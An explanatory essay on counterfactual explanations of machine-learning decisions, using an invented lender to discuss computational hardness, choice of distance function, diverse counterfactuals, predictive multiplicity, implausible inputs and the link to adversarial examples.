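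NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" is quick to check, given the right evidence. "Is there a counterfactual that changes at most five factors?" is one of them, since anyone can check a proposed counterfactual by counting its changes and running the model once. A question is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other question in NP can be quickly translated into it. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete question would therefore solve them all, including many scheduling and routing problems that people have worked on for decades. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

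A "no" is different, because nobody knows a comparably quick way to confirm, for every model, that there is nothing smaller.

These are the main results that Artelt and colleagues collect:

| Model | One model | Several models combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceptron | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| ReLU network | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Monotonic classifier | polynomial time | not listed |

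A question is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every question in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nearest-neighbour models copy the decision from the most similar past cases. For these models, deciding whether a change within a given size can flip the decision is NP-complete when the factors are yes-or-no. When the factors are continuous, it is NP-complete if distance is the sum of the changes, but takes polynomial time if distance is measured in a straight line.

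The entry for monotonic classifiers needs a qualification, because the algorithm it rests on, by Marques-Silva and colleagues, finds a locally minimal set, which may not be the smallest. The lender with documents shows that the smallest set is hard to find even for a monotonic model. If the lender has many checks, each accepting either of two documents, and different checks can share documents in any pattern, then finding the fewest documents that pass every check is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete in its yes-or-no form. Barceló and colleagues use the same problem to prove that finding the smallest change is hard for ReLU networks. A network with one hidden layer can represent this lender by using one hidden unit per check, which outputs 1 if both of that check's documents are missing and 0 otherwise.

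The lender example also shows why combining perceptrons makes the problem hard. Each of the four checks needs only one perceptron, because it tests whether at least one of two documents is present. Adding three perceptrons that always vote to refuse means that a majority, four votes out of seven, requires all four checks to pass. Each perceptron is trivial to explain on its own, but it is hard to find the fewest documents that satisfy many of them together.

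### Is it easier to get close?

If the smallest change is too hard to find, a guarantee that the change found is at most twice as large might be enough. Artelt and colleagues study such guarantees for an objective like the one in the penalty search, the squared miss plus a weighted penalty on the change. They prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of 2ⁿ of the best value, where n is the size of the model. The same holds if the exponent is any other polynomial in n. The result covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, averages of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes-or-no inputs.

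The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables can satisfy a set of clauses, each with three options, such as "x₁ is false, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false". Artelt and colleagues turn the clauses into a network:

1. Give each variable two inputs, one for "true" and one for "false".
2. Add a hidden unit for each clause, which outputs 0 if the inputs satisfy the clause and at least a huge number M if they don't.
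3. Add a hidden unit for each variable, which outputs M if both of its inputs are on.
4. Add up the units, and ask for a counterfactual with an output of 0.

The output is 0 when the inputs satisfy all the clauses, and at least M when they contain a contradiction or leave a clause unsatisfied. Suppose there are five variables, so ten inputs, and each flipped input adds 1 to the objective. If the clauses can all be satisfied, the best objective is at most 10, so an algorithm guaranteed to come within a factor of 1,000 of the best must return an input whose objective is at most 10,000. If M is 101, any input that misses the target has an objective of at least 101² = 10,201. The algorithm therefore has to return an input that hits the target, and that input solves the 3-SAT problem. A larger factor only requires a larger M. Even a huge M takes few digits to write, so the network stays small.

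For the other two kinds of model, they use either a small tree for each clause or eight stored cases for each clause, which cover every setting of its three variables.

In this construction, the hard part is reaching the target output at all, and the size of the change hardly matters. A lender's applicants are usually in a better position, because many other people have been approved. If an applicant is described by 20 yes-or-no factors, any valid counterfactual changes at most 20 of them, and the smallest changes at least one. When distance is the number of changes, any valid counterfactual is therefore at most 20 times as large as the smallest. The exponential factor is the worst case for a search that doesn't know any input with the desired output.

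For the size of the change, Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Weng and colleagues on ReLU networks with n neurons. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a change much less than ln n (the natural logarithm of n) times the smallest one, when distance is the sum of the changes. For 1,000 neurons, ln n is about 7. This factor is far smaller than 2ⁿ, but under the same assumption, the result still rules out a polynomial-time guarantee of the smallest change.

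### What hardness means in practice

All these results concern the worst case. They show that no fast algorithm works for every model of a given type, and the proofs use networks built to be difficult. Finding the smallest change is NP-hard for random forests, but MACE took less than two minutes on average on the forests it was tested on. A bank that can run its own small model thousands of times a second can test every combination of 20 yes-or-no factors in minutes, even though larger inputs may be impractical to search.

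Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that a worst-case analysis may not capture what makes a model hard to explain in practice. As a first step toward a finer analysis, they compare networks of different depths. Assuming a further conjecture about complexity, they show that for networks whose weights have limited precision, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6.

Most of the results also assume discrete inputs. Artelt and colleagues say that little is known about continuous inputs unless the problem is convex, which roughly means that a search can't get stuck in a local minimum. For a gradient search on an ordinary neural network, nobody can generally say how far the result is from the smallest change. Artelt and colleagues suggest that researchers study average cases and aim for counterfactuals that are good enough, since heuristics often produce useful ones. They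 argue that the choice of model may have to be restricted where the law or the application requires the smallest change.

Another way to reduce the work is to limit the values that a search may use. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2023) replaces abnormal values with the nearest end of a normal range, so a body mass index of 40 becomes 24.9. The search then only has to choose which values to replace, and it uses a logic solver to look for all the locally minimal sets. If the solver finds every set, the smallest one is the smallest change possible with those replacement values. A different value might allow a smaller change, since lowering the body mass index to 30 might have been enough. There can also be too many sets to list. The model with the secret combination of 10, for example, has 167,951.

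A company can give a partial guarantee without a full proof. If it stops MACE after the five steps shown earlier, it can tell the applicant that two more years in work would be enough and that no change smaller than 1.75 units would be. It could also take a counterfactual from a faster method and use the solver only to find a lower limit on the smallest change. If the counterfactual's distance is close to the lower limit, finding the exact minimum hardly matters.

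## Why does one decision have many counterfactuals, and which should be reported?

Even an exact solver finds the smallest change only under the distance function it is given. The applicant with an income of £30,000 and 4 years in work could reach the decision boundary exactly with £10,000 more income, two more years in work, or a mixture such as £5,000 more income and one more year.

### Four distance settings for one applicant

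A distance function needs a unit for each factor and a rule for combining the changes. Two common units and two common rules give these answers:

| One unit of change | Rule | Smallest change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £1,000 or one year | Sum of the changes | 2 years |
| £1,000 or one year | Straight-line distance | £385 and 1.92 years |
| One standard deviation (£15,000 or 3 years) | Sum of the changes | £10,000, 2 years or any mixture |
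| One standard deviation (£15,000 or 3 years) | Straight-line distance | £5,000 and 1 year |

In the top two rows, all or most of the change goes to years in work, because a year adds five times as many points as £1,000.

The bottom two rows assume that the standard deviation in the data (a measure of how widely values vary) is £15,000 for income and 3 years for time in work. One standard deviation of either factor then adds 1.5 points. Minimising straight-line distance splits the change evenly between the two factors. If the changes are summed instead, every mixture ties at two thirds of a standard deviation.

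A small change in the standard deviation of income would break this tie. If it were £15,100, one standard deviation of income would add 1.51 points, and the smallest change would be £10,000 more income with no extra years. If it were £14,900, the smallest change would be two more years with no extra income. A few new applicants in the data could therefore switch the explanation from income to years, even though the lender's rule stays the same. Straight-line distance is less sensitive to such shifts. At £15,100 it gives an increase of £5,033 and 0.99 years, but the applicant always has to change both factors.

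The formula that Wachter and colleagues print for the scaled straight-line distance also contains an error. It divides each squared change by the standard deviation instead of by the standard deviation squared. For the lender, the printed formula gives £1,667 and 1.67 years if income is in thousands of pounds, but £2 and 2 years if income is in pounds. The correct formula gives the same result in either unit.

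The same effect appears on a trained network. An earlier version of the paper by Wachter and colleagues includes a law student with an exam score of 36 and a grade average of 3.9. The model predicted a first-year grade slightly above average, and they searched for changes that would make the prediction average:

| Search | Race | Exam score | Grade average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original input | 0 | 36 | 3.9 |
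| Straight-line distance, raw units | 2.02 | 39.2 | 2.6 |
| The same, with race restricted to 0 or 1 | 0 | 38.2 | 1.2 |
| Straight-line distance, scaled by standard deviation | 0 | 32.4 | 3.8 |

The prediction depended on the exam score according to the bottom row, but on the grade average according to the row above it, where the exam score rises even though the prediction has to fall. The race value of 2.02 is as meaningless as those the search gave for other students.

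The table also suggests that one search failed to find the closest counterfactual. In raw units, the counterfactual with a race value of 2.02 is 4.0 away from the original input, while the one with race at 0 is 3.5 away. The unrestricted search could have returned the closer one, so it probably stopped in a local minimum. The published version of the paper uses other students, including the one whose grade average the search raised to 8.4.

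### Where the different answers come from

Even a perfect search can leave ties between counterfactuals. Suppose an applicant has answered "no" to 20 questions and the lender requires any three answers to be "yes". She then has 1,140 equally small counterfactuals. With 40 questions and six required "yes" answers, she has 3.8 million. Fernández-Loría and colleagues warn that the number of explanations may grow exponentially with the number of factors. A solver returns whichever one it reaches first, which may depend only on the order of the questions on the form.

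Getting stuck in a local minimum is a fault of the search, and a better search avoids it. Random seeds cause a similar problem in methods that sample, such as Growing Spheres, and in methods that start from random points. The lender could fix the seed so that an applicant who asks twice gets the same answer, but another seed might have given her a different answer that was just as good.

Methods also differ in what they minimise. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one credit applicant and got widely varying explanations. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, give an example that shows how far apart the answers can be. A 36-year-old borrower with an income of 2,700 had paid 30 to 59 days late three times and more than 90 days late four times. These were three methods' suggestions:

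| Method | Suggested change |
| --- | --- |
| Growing Spheres | Small changes to all eight factors, including 0.08 less income and −0.13 property loans |
| Integer programming | One fewer payment 30 to 59 days late, but two more payments 60 to 89 days late |
| Search guided by a model of the data | No late payments, about 54 more income, and slightly less debt |

Only the bottom row is advice anyone would give a borrower, and it requires by far the largest change in her payment record.

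The choice of model is another source of different answers. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) credits Marx and colleagues with the term predictive multiplicity, which describes a prediction problem for which competing models give conflicting predictions. Suppose the lender's analysts had also trained a model that approves an application when

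> 0.15 × income (in £ thousands) + 0.25 × years in work − 6.5

is at least 0, and that it made as few mistakes on past loans as the lender's current model. The applicant scores −1 on this model too. Two more years in work would bring her only to −0.5, so the alternative model would still refuse her. An extra £10,000 would satisfy both models, and so would £5,000 with one more year. If £1,000 and one year each count as one unit, the smallest change for the current model is 2 units, but the smallest that satisfies both is 4 units (four more years).

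The explanation "two more years" is still true of the model that refused her. But the lender could just as easily have used the other model, and might switch to it before the two years are up.

Pawelczyk and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average size of the change needed to satisfy two models at once, assuming that a person's score indicates how far she is from the decision boundary. The limit rises with the gap between the two models' scores for the people they refuse. It doesn't depend directly on overall accuracy, so satisfying two equally accurate models can still require a large change.

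They also used two credit datasets to generate counterfactuals for one model and test them on others. Counterfactuals from the search guided by a model of the data stayed valid more often than those from Growing Spheres or integer programming in almost every test, but they required larger changes. The models could differ in error rate by up to five percentage points. Many lenders would not call two such models equally good, so the tests may overstate how often a counterfactual fails on a model the lender would have considered.

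### Searching for several counterfactuals at once

If there is no single right counterfactual to report, a company can report several. Wachter and colleagues suggest doing this with the counterfactuals found by starting the search from different points. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), a review of later methods, presents varied sets of counterfactuals as a way to serve people whose needs are unknown.

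DiCE, the best-known of these methods, comes from Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) still uses it as a standard method for comparison. DiCE searches for k counterfactuals together, by following the gradient of

> average penalty for missing the other decision + λ₁ × average distance from the original input − λ₂ × det(K)

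The last term rewards variety. K is a table with a row and a column for each counterfactual, and the entry for counterfactuals i and j is

> 1 / (1 + distance between i and j)

The entry for a pair of counterfactuals is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The determinant, det(K), is a single number computed from the whole table. For a set of two counterfactuals it is 1 − s², where s is their entry in the table, so it is 0 if they are identical and close to 1 if they are very different. In a larger set, one pair of duplicates makes the determinant 0, however varied the others are.

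For the invented lender, suppose that £15,000 or 3 years counts as one unit, and that the distance is the average change over the two factors. Mothilal and colleagues use λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1. Leaving the first term aside for now, several pairs of counterfactuals compare as follows, with lower totals better:

| Pair | Average distance from applicant | Distance between the two | det(K) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
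| £10,000; £10,000 again | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| £10,000; £5,000 and 1 year | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 | −0.27 |
| £10,000; 2 years | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.64 | −0.47 |
| £15,000; 3 years | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| £30,000; 6 years | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.89 | −0.39 |

Every counterfactual in the top three rows is equally far from the applicant, so only the determinant separates their totals, and the pair that offers income alone and years alone gets the best one. The determinant can also favour larger changes than the applicant needs. The fourth row gets a better total than the third, although £10,000 or 2 years would be enough, because moving both counterfactuals further out also moves them apart. The determinant can never exceed 1, so at some point the extra distance outweighs the extra variety, as in the bottom row.

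The first term pushes the counterfactuals further than needed to flip the decision. Its penalty is max(0, 1 − score), where a score of 0 means a 50% probability of the other decision and a score of 1 means about 73%. If the lender's score worked this way, the best pair would be £20,000 and 4 years, twice what the applicant needs. DiCE users should therefore bisect between each counterfactual and the original input before reporting it. This would bring the two changes back to £10,000 and 2 years. DiCE's own clean-up step only restores numbers that changed very little.

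Overshooting also happens in practice. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) compares DiCE with the rival method it presents, using data on credit card defaults. With a logistic regression model, both methods always succeeded, but the average length of the changes was 35.28 for DiCE and 7.23 for the rival.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 people from each of four datasets and found that nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and different from one another. Using random starting points alone, as Wachter and colleagues suggested, worked much worse on the dataset with the fewest numerical factors, where most of the results were duplicates or invalid when ten counterfactuals were requested per person. This method can produce duplicates because many starting points can lead to the same minimum.

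A varied set of counterfactuals may still contain none that a person can use. One applicant in the tests had a loan grade of D from LendingClub, an online lender, and the model predicted a default. DiCE returned four counterfactuals that varied the applicant's income, years of employment, loan purpose and home state. But all four also raised the loan grade to A or B, which LendingClub sets, not the applicant. The determinant only measures how much the options differ, so someone has to specify which factors the search must not change.

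It is also unclear how many counterfactuals to report. Mothilal and colleagues simulated a reader who assumes that each new applicant gets the same decision as the most similar example shown. The reader's guesses improved quickly as the number of counterfactuals grew, and two seemed almost enough. The tests involved no people, and real readers may use the examples differently. Mothilal and colleagues also mention that too many options may make it harder to choose.

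### The choice of counterfactual decides which factor gets the blame

The lender can truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with £10,000 more income. It can also truthfully say that two more years in work would have been enough on her current income. If the lender mentions only one of these factors, she'll think that factor was the problem.

Another of DiCE's examples shows what can depend on this. Mothilal and colleagues trained a model to predict which people awaiting a bail decision would reoffend. It predicted that an African-American woman over 45, with ten earlier offences and a felony charge, would do so. Among the counterfactuals for her were these:

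- The same woman, recorded as Caucasian.
- The same woman, with nine earlier offences and a misdemeanour charge.

Both counterfactuals flip the prediction. A court that saw only the one with the lesser charge would conclude that the model had responded to the seriousness of the case. The other shows that changing her recorded race was enough to flip the prediction, which would give her lawyer strong grounds to challenge it.

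People can't change their race, so a search for steps they could take should hold it fixed. Mothilal and colleagues expect users to set such restrictions. But a search with race fixed can never return a counterfactual in which changing race flips the decision, so it can't expose that bias. Wachter and colleagues list three separate aims of an explanation: understanding a decision, contesting it, and getting a better one next time. A list of counterfactuals limited to factors people can change can't serve all three. It makes more sense to run two searches, one that can vary every factor, for checking the decision, and one that varies only the changeable factors, for advice.

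Fernández-Loría and colleagues are less worried about having many explanations, because a search can rank them by relevance and show the most relevant ones. In one of their studies, which explained decisions based on people's Facebook Likes, they used the number of Likes as the measure of relevance. Ranking makes a long list manageable, but someone still has to choose the measure. A lender that ranks changes by how common they are will report different factors from one that ranks them by how quickly people can make them.

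*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes another approach, which runs several good methods and selects from all their results. The selected counterfactuals were competitive with those of the best single method. Combining methods makes the result depend less on the quirks of one algorithm, though the selection again needs criteria. The choice matters most when the company's interests differ from the applicant's. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* points out that the company then has a reason to pick the explanation that suits it.

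### Whose costs count?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that no distance function computed from data measures which change is easiest for the applicant. Her example is a person who could get a loan either by cutting her debt by $5,000 and raising her savings by 50%, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. Only the applicant can tell which is easier. How hard each change is for her is difficult to find out, and it may change as she tries, for instance if a raise turns out to be harder to get than she expected.

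The objection is right about distance functions. Dividing by the standard deviation makes £15,000 of income count as much as three years in work because those are the standard deviations among applicants. It doesn't account for how hard it is for a particular person to earn £15,000 more.

One way to choose is to ask the applicant. For the invented lender, a single question may be enough: would she rather find £10,000 more income or wait two more years? If every extra £1,000 is equally hard to earn and every extra year equally hard to wait, the difficulty of any mixture lies between the difficulties of these two options, so no mixture can be easier than the one she prefers. But suppose she can earn £5,000 more by working overtime, while anything beyond that would require a new job. Then £5,000 and one more year may be easiest, but she wasn't asked about that combination.

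*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) criticizes methods that let people pick from a fixed set of options, because the set may not contain an easy one. Its method has people compare options, estimates from their answers how hard different changes would be for them, and uses those estimates in the search. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) also starts with questions, then takes into account all the levels of difficulty consistent with the person's answers. This is sensible, since a few answers can't determine exactly how hard each change would be.

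There is some evidence that people would like the results. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) describes 100 invented users, each with a profile and a set of preferences. Annotators answering as these users preferred the new method's suggestion in 57% of cases and an established method's in 25%, with no preference in the rest. But the annotators were given the preferences, so the study doesn't show that real applicants could state theirs accurately, which is the step Rudin considers difficult.

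An applicant could ask for another counterfactual later, when some changes have become harder or easier to make. If her employer refuses the raise, she could ask the lender for a counterfactual that relies on more years in work. This works only if the lender still uses the same model, or can at least tell her what has changed.

The lender could also show her several options or let her explore the model herself. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan discuss both approaches, as well as learning more about the applicant, and suggest that exploration could start from a varied set of counterfactuals. They warn that any of these approaches may reveal enough for someone to reconstruct the model. For the invented lender, two counterfactuals on the boundary are enough. If an applicant knows that the rule is linear,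 and that £40,000 with 4 years and £30,000 with 6 years are both just sufficient, she can draw a line through the two points and work out the decision on every other application.

Rudin would see this as an argument for publishing the rule. The applicant could work out every counterfactual from the lender's short formula and choose the one that suits her best, without telling anyone how hard each change would be for her. A neural network has no such formula, but Rudin says she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. In *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023) agree that developers should try interpretable models first, but think that giving up black boxes altogether is unrealistic for now and would mean missed opportunities.

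A lender that keeps its black box can still report the range of answers by listing, for each numerical factor, the smallest change that would have flipped the decision with everything else unchanged. This list doesn't depend on the distance function. Under all four of the settings above, the smallest raise that is sufficient alone is £10,000, and the smallest wait is two years. If the decision flips only once in each factor's range, binary search can produce the list for 20 factors in 140 queries, using seven per factor.

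The list leaves out combinations, so it would miss the applicant's combination of overtime and one more year. Sometimes changing a single factor isn't enough, and the lender then has to search for combinations and choose a distance function after all. The lender should say which function it used and let the applicant enter her own combination to see whether the model would approve her.

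## Why do searches return inputs that could not occur?

Neither measuring distance nor querying the model checks whether anyone could submit the changed input, so a search can give a law student a race value of 2.02, or a grade average of 8.4 on a scale that ends at 4.

Training makes a model's outputs mostly right on the training examples, but gives it no feedback on the other inputs it can be run on. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) explains that the nearest flip is often one of these other inputs because the training examples fill a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and examples with different outputs tend to lie far apart. Even with only black and white pixels, there are about 10²³⁶ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels, and almost none of them look like a digit. A search that starts from a handwritten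 3 stops at the nearest flip it finds. If the model misclassifies an image close to the 3, the search returns that image because it is nearer than any real 8 or 9.

The same can happen with a loan form. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a model that is trained on past loans and also uses age. The lender has never lent to anyone under 18, so its data doesn't determine how the model treats a 17-year-old. If the model happens to approve 17-year-olds, the smallest change that flips the decision for a rejected 20-year-old may be to lower her age to 17.

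Freiesleben expects searches to return inputs that could not occur less often with forms than with images. Models that use a few meaningful factors often extrapolate better, and a distance function that favours few changes tends to preserve the relationships between the other factors.

### Three faults

Some counterfactuals contain a value that can't exist. One search by Wachter and colleagues changed a student's grade average from 3.7 to −1.6. Anyone who knows the grading scale can see that this is impossible without checking the student's other data.

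Other counterfactuals contain only ordinary values, but in a combination that hardly ever occurs. If the 20-year-old applicant had worked for six years instead of four, she would have started at 14. Checking each factor separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because plenty of applicants are 20 and plenty have worked for six years.

A third fault is that a person may be unable to make the suggested change, even when the counterfactual describes an ordinary applicant. A 30-year-old with four years in work can't become a 30-year-old with six, because she will be 32 by then. Suppose the lender subtracts 0.2 points for each year of age, with the formula's constant adjusted so that she still scores −1. Each further year in work then adds 0.5 points and subtracts 0.2. Her score is −0.4 after two years and −0.1 after three, so she has to wait four years for approval, rather than the two years found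 by the search that held her age fixed.

Freiesleben describes a similar applicant, who learns that she would have got the loan if her salary had been €5,000 higher and she had had one fewer outstanding loan. By the time she has done both, she may be five years older, and the bank may refuse her because of her age.

### The same search as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. DeepFool, a method for attacking image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name" and recommend borrowing techniques from adversarial attacks. The optimisation is the same, although most attacks spread tiny changes over many pixels and an explanation should change only a few factors.

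Images altered to fool classifiers seem to work because they lie slightly outside the space of real images. Wachter and colleagues therefore argued that a counterfactual should come from a possible world, and they considered this at least as important as being close to the original input. They thought counterfactuals couldn't reliably explain image classifiers until researchers had better ways to characterise real images.

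For the invented lender, the attack and the explanation are identical. On a linear model, DeepFool changes each factor by

> |score| × weight of the factor ÷ sum of the squared weights

The squared weights add up to 0.26, so this gives the familiar £385 and 1.92 years, the smallest change under straight-line distance.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) show in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* that the penalty search and two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, can all be set up to find the same change on a linear model. The setting they print for the penalty search is wrong because it would give distance a negative weight for this lender. The results instead match as the weight on distance shrinks towards zero.

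They also ran the methods on real data about incomes and bail decisions. For each person and method, they ranked the factors by how much the method changed them, then compared the rankings (a correlation of 1 means the same order). The average correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00 when the attack and the counterfactual method worked in similar ways, and fell as low as 0.63 when they didn't. The methods probably looked more alike than they would in practice, because every factor was free to change and all methods used straight-line distance. A lender would normally fix some factors and prefer a change to only one or two.

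Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard counterfactual explanations and adversarial attacks as formally equivalent and attribute the difference between them to meaning. A person understands what an extra £10,000 of income means, but not what it means for pixel 412 to be slightly brighter.

Freiesleben disagrees that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent, because an adversarial example has to be an input that the model gets wrong. A classifier that read every digit correctly would still have counterfactuals, since some change turns a 3 into a 9, but it would have no adversarial examples. This is a good argument, and it suggests checking any counterfactual by asking what the right output would be. The check is harder to apply to loans, because nobody knows whether an invented applicant would have repaid, and there is no right answer for a student with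 an impossible grade average of 8.4.

Researchers also disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Among the theories Freiesleben lists is one by Szegedy and colleagues that they lie in regions with very little data. Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute them to patterns in the training data that help the model predict but that people don't use. If that theory is right, some strange flips reflect patterns the model has learned, and aren't just unreliable predictions in regions where it had little data.

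### Flips with no example behind them

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, measured how often a model has flips that no real example supports. They call a counterfactual justified if small steps can lead from it to a correctly classified training example without changing the model's output along the way. An unjustified counterfactual lies in a pocket, a region where the model gives the other output although no such example connects to it.

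Their test looks for pockets around one input at a time:

1. Find the nearest training example that the model correctly gives the other output. Its distance from the input sets the radius of the search.
2. Draw many random inputs within that radius and query them all.
3. Group the flipped inputs into clusters by linking those that lie close together. The cluster that contains the training example is justified.
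4. For each remaining cluster, sample in wider and wider layers, in case it connects to a training example further away. If the cluster stops growing before it reaches one, it is a pocket.

These are the results for four of their five combinations of data and model. The last column covers only the riskiest inputs, those with pockets accounting for more than a quarter of the flips nearby:

| Data and model | Inputs with a pocket nearby | Average share of nearby flips in pockets | Growing Spheres results that were justified |
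| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House prices, support vector machine | 29% | 6% | 93% |
| Invented half-moon shapes, random forest | 37% | 7% | 67% |
| House prices, random forest | 63% | 16% | 84% |
| Reoffending, random forest | 81% | 27% | 94% |

The searches didn't land in pockets very often, although pockets were common and Laugel and colleagues conclude that the risk is high. On the reoffending data, only 6% of Growing Spheres' results were unjustified, even for the riskiest inputs. Two other methods did as well or better on every dataset, perhaps because they accepted larger changes.

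A model's accuracy is a poor indicator of whether it has pockets. In one illustration, a forest of three trees correctly classified 98% of the half-moon test data but still had a pocket beside one of the inputs. Test data usually come from the same regions as training data, so accuracy doesn't measure how the model behaves where it had little or no training data.

A linear model has no isolated pockets of approved inputs. If the invented lender approves two applications, it also approves every application on the straight line between them, so a path to some approved borrower always exists. But the lender would also approve an income of £70,000 with minus two years in work, which scores exactly 0. That counterfactual is justified, provided that the lender has correctly approved at least one real borrower, even though nobody can have worked for minus two years. Laugel and colleagues' test detects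 unsupported predictions, but someone still has to check separately whether the input could exist.

### Limits and penalties

An applicant can't learn which inputs are plausible by querying the lender's model, because the model returns a decision for any input, plausible or not. Every remedy therefore needs information from another source, and limiting the search to plausible inputs can also make it harder to solve exactly.

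Range limits need only the lowest and highest value of each factor. Wachter and colleagues used the ranges in the training data to limit their search on the diabetes dataset. Limits of 0 and 1 for race would rule out a value of 2.02, but not 0.3, which is also impossible. Ruling out one impossible value can also push the search towards another. For the student whose grade average rose to 8.4, the unrestricted search had returned an average of 2.9 and a race value of −1.0. The search returned 8.4 only after Wachter and colleagues restricted race to 0 or 1.

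Wang and colleagues use normal ranges, which adds the stronger assumption that abnormal values caused the unwanted output. This assumption makes sense for a patient with a body mass index of 40, but it doesn't help a refused applicant whose values are all normal, because the search has nothing to replace.

Fixing a factor can also produce impossible inputs. If the lender fixes age, the search can no longer make a 30-year-old applicant younger, but it can give her two more years of work while leaving her at 30.

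Penalties for unusual inputs can catch bad combinations of values, but they need the training data, or at least an estimate of how densely the data cover each region. MOC measures the distance to the nearest real example, but only as one of four aims, and it still suggested a glucose level that nobody could survive. A heavier penalty creates a different problem for people who are unusual themselves. If few past applicants retrained at 50, the search will push someone who did towards the values of people with more conventional careers, even if a small change to her own application would have flipped the decision.

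### Paths through real examples

A counterfactual in a dense region may still be out of reach. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give the example of mortgage applicants with few skills whom a lender tells to double their salaries. Many people earn that much, but these applicants would probably have to gain skills first. The FACE method therefore looks for a route as well as a destination:

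1. Treat each training example as a point. Link two points if they are close together and the move between them is possible. A rule can forbid moves that change someone's sex or make her younger.
2. Give each link a length, which is the distance between the points multiplied by a weight. The weight is larger where the data are sparser.
3. Mark as targets the examples that the model gives the wanted output with enough confidence, in regions with enough data.
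4. Find the shortest path from the original input to a target.

The weight in the experiments is −log(density). If density runs from 0 to 1, a step through a region with a density of 0.01 counts as 6.6 times as long as the same step at 0.5. The first step of the published pseudocode is wrong. It leaves two points unlinked only if they are far apart and the move between them is possible, so it links distant points whenever the move is impossible.

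Suppose the invented lender once refused someone with an income of £32,000 and 5 years in work, and approved someone with £34,000 and 6 years. FACE could build a path from the applicant, who has £30,000 and 4 years, through the first person to the second. It only returns real examples, so it can't return a negative number of years. But it also can't show that six years in work on £30,000 would have been enough, unless the data includes someone like that.

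Its results also depend heavily on the settings. On a small invented dataset, Poyiadzi and colleagues tried linking each point to its nearest neighbours within a maximum distance:

| Neighbours | Maximum distance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.25 | no counterfactual |
| 4 | 0.35 | a good one |
| 10 | 0.80 | a bad one |

"FACE: Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations" suggests starting with strict settings and relaxing them until a counterfactual appears. This worked on the paper's invented data, where the results could be checked on a chart. With 20 factors, nobody could see whether the first counterfactual to appear was a good one. The only other test was on two images of a zero, which FACE turned step by step into an eight. The paper leaves tests on real changing data for later.

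FACE can also require a lot of memory. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, a common implementation needs memory that grows with the square of the number of examples, so the paper's experiments used only a sample of the data. With 50,000 past applicants, the table of links between them has 2.5 billion entries. A smaller sample leaves larger gaps between examples, which may remove the paths FACE needs.

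A more basic weakness is that each point on the path is a different person. Past applicants at £30,000, £32,000 and £34,000 show that all three incomes are common, but not that anyone moved from one to the next. Records that follow the same people over several years would be better evidence. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) also uses a graph with limits on feasible changes, but looks for counterfactuals for whole groups, so that an auditor can compare how a model treats different groups.

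### Searching through a generator

A generative model learns to produce new inputs that resemble its training data. C-CHVAE, one of the methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues examined, uses a generative model in which an encoder compresses an application into a short list of numbers and a decoder turns such a list back into an application. The search changes the list slightly, decodes it and runs the lender's model on the result, making larger changes until the decision flips. The search can keep protected factors such as sex at their original values.

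This method can find realistic inputs that aren't in the data, which FACE can't. It relies on the decoder producing only realistic applications, but the decoder is a learned model and can make mistakes where it had few training examples. A small change to the short list can also cause a large change in the application.

Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that C-CHVAE solves the same problem as an attack designed to find natural-looking adversarial examples, provided that no factors are fixed and both methods use the same generator. So even a counterfactual that looks realistic may be an input that the model gets wrong.

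### Actions and their effects

None of these methods has to account for the fact that working another year makes someone a year older. A causal model supplies this kind of information as equations that describe how changing one factor affects the others. Karimi and colleagues, who built the exact solver MACE, later used causal models to search for recourse. Freiesleben describes their search as looking for the smallest intervention that changes the decision. The search can limit the number of actions a person takes without limiting the number of factors that change as a result.

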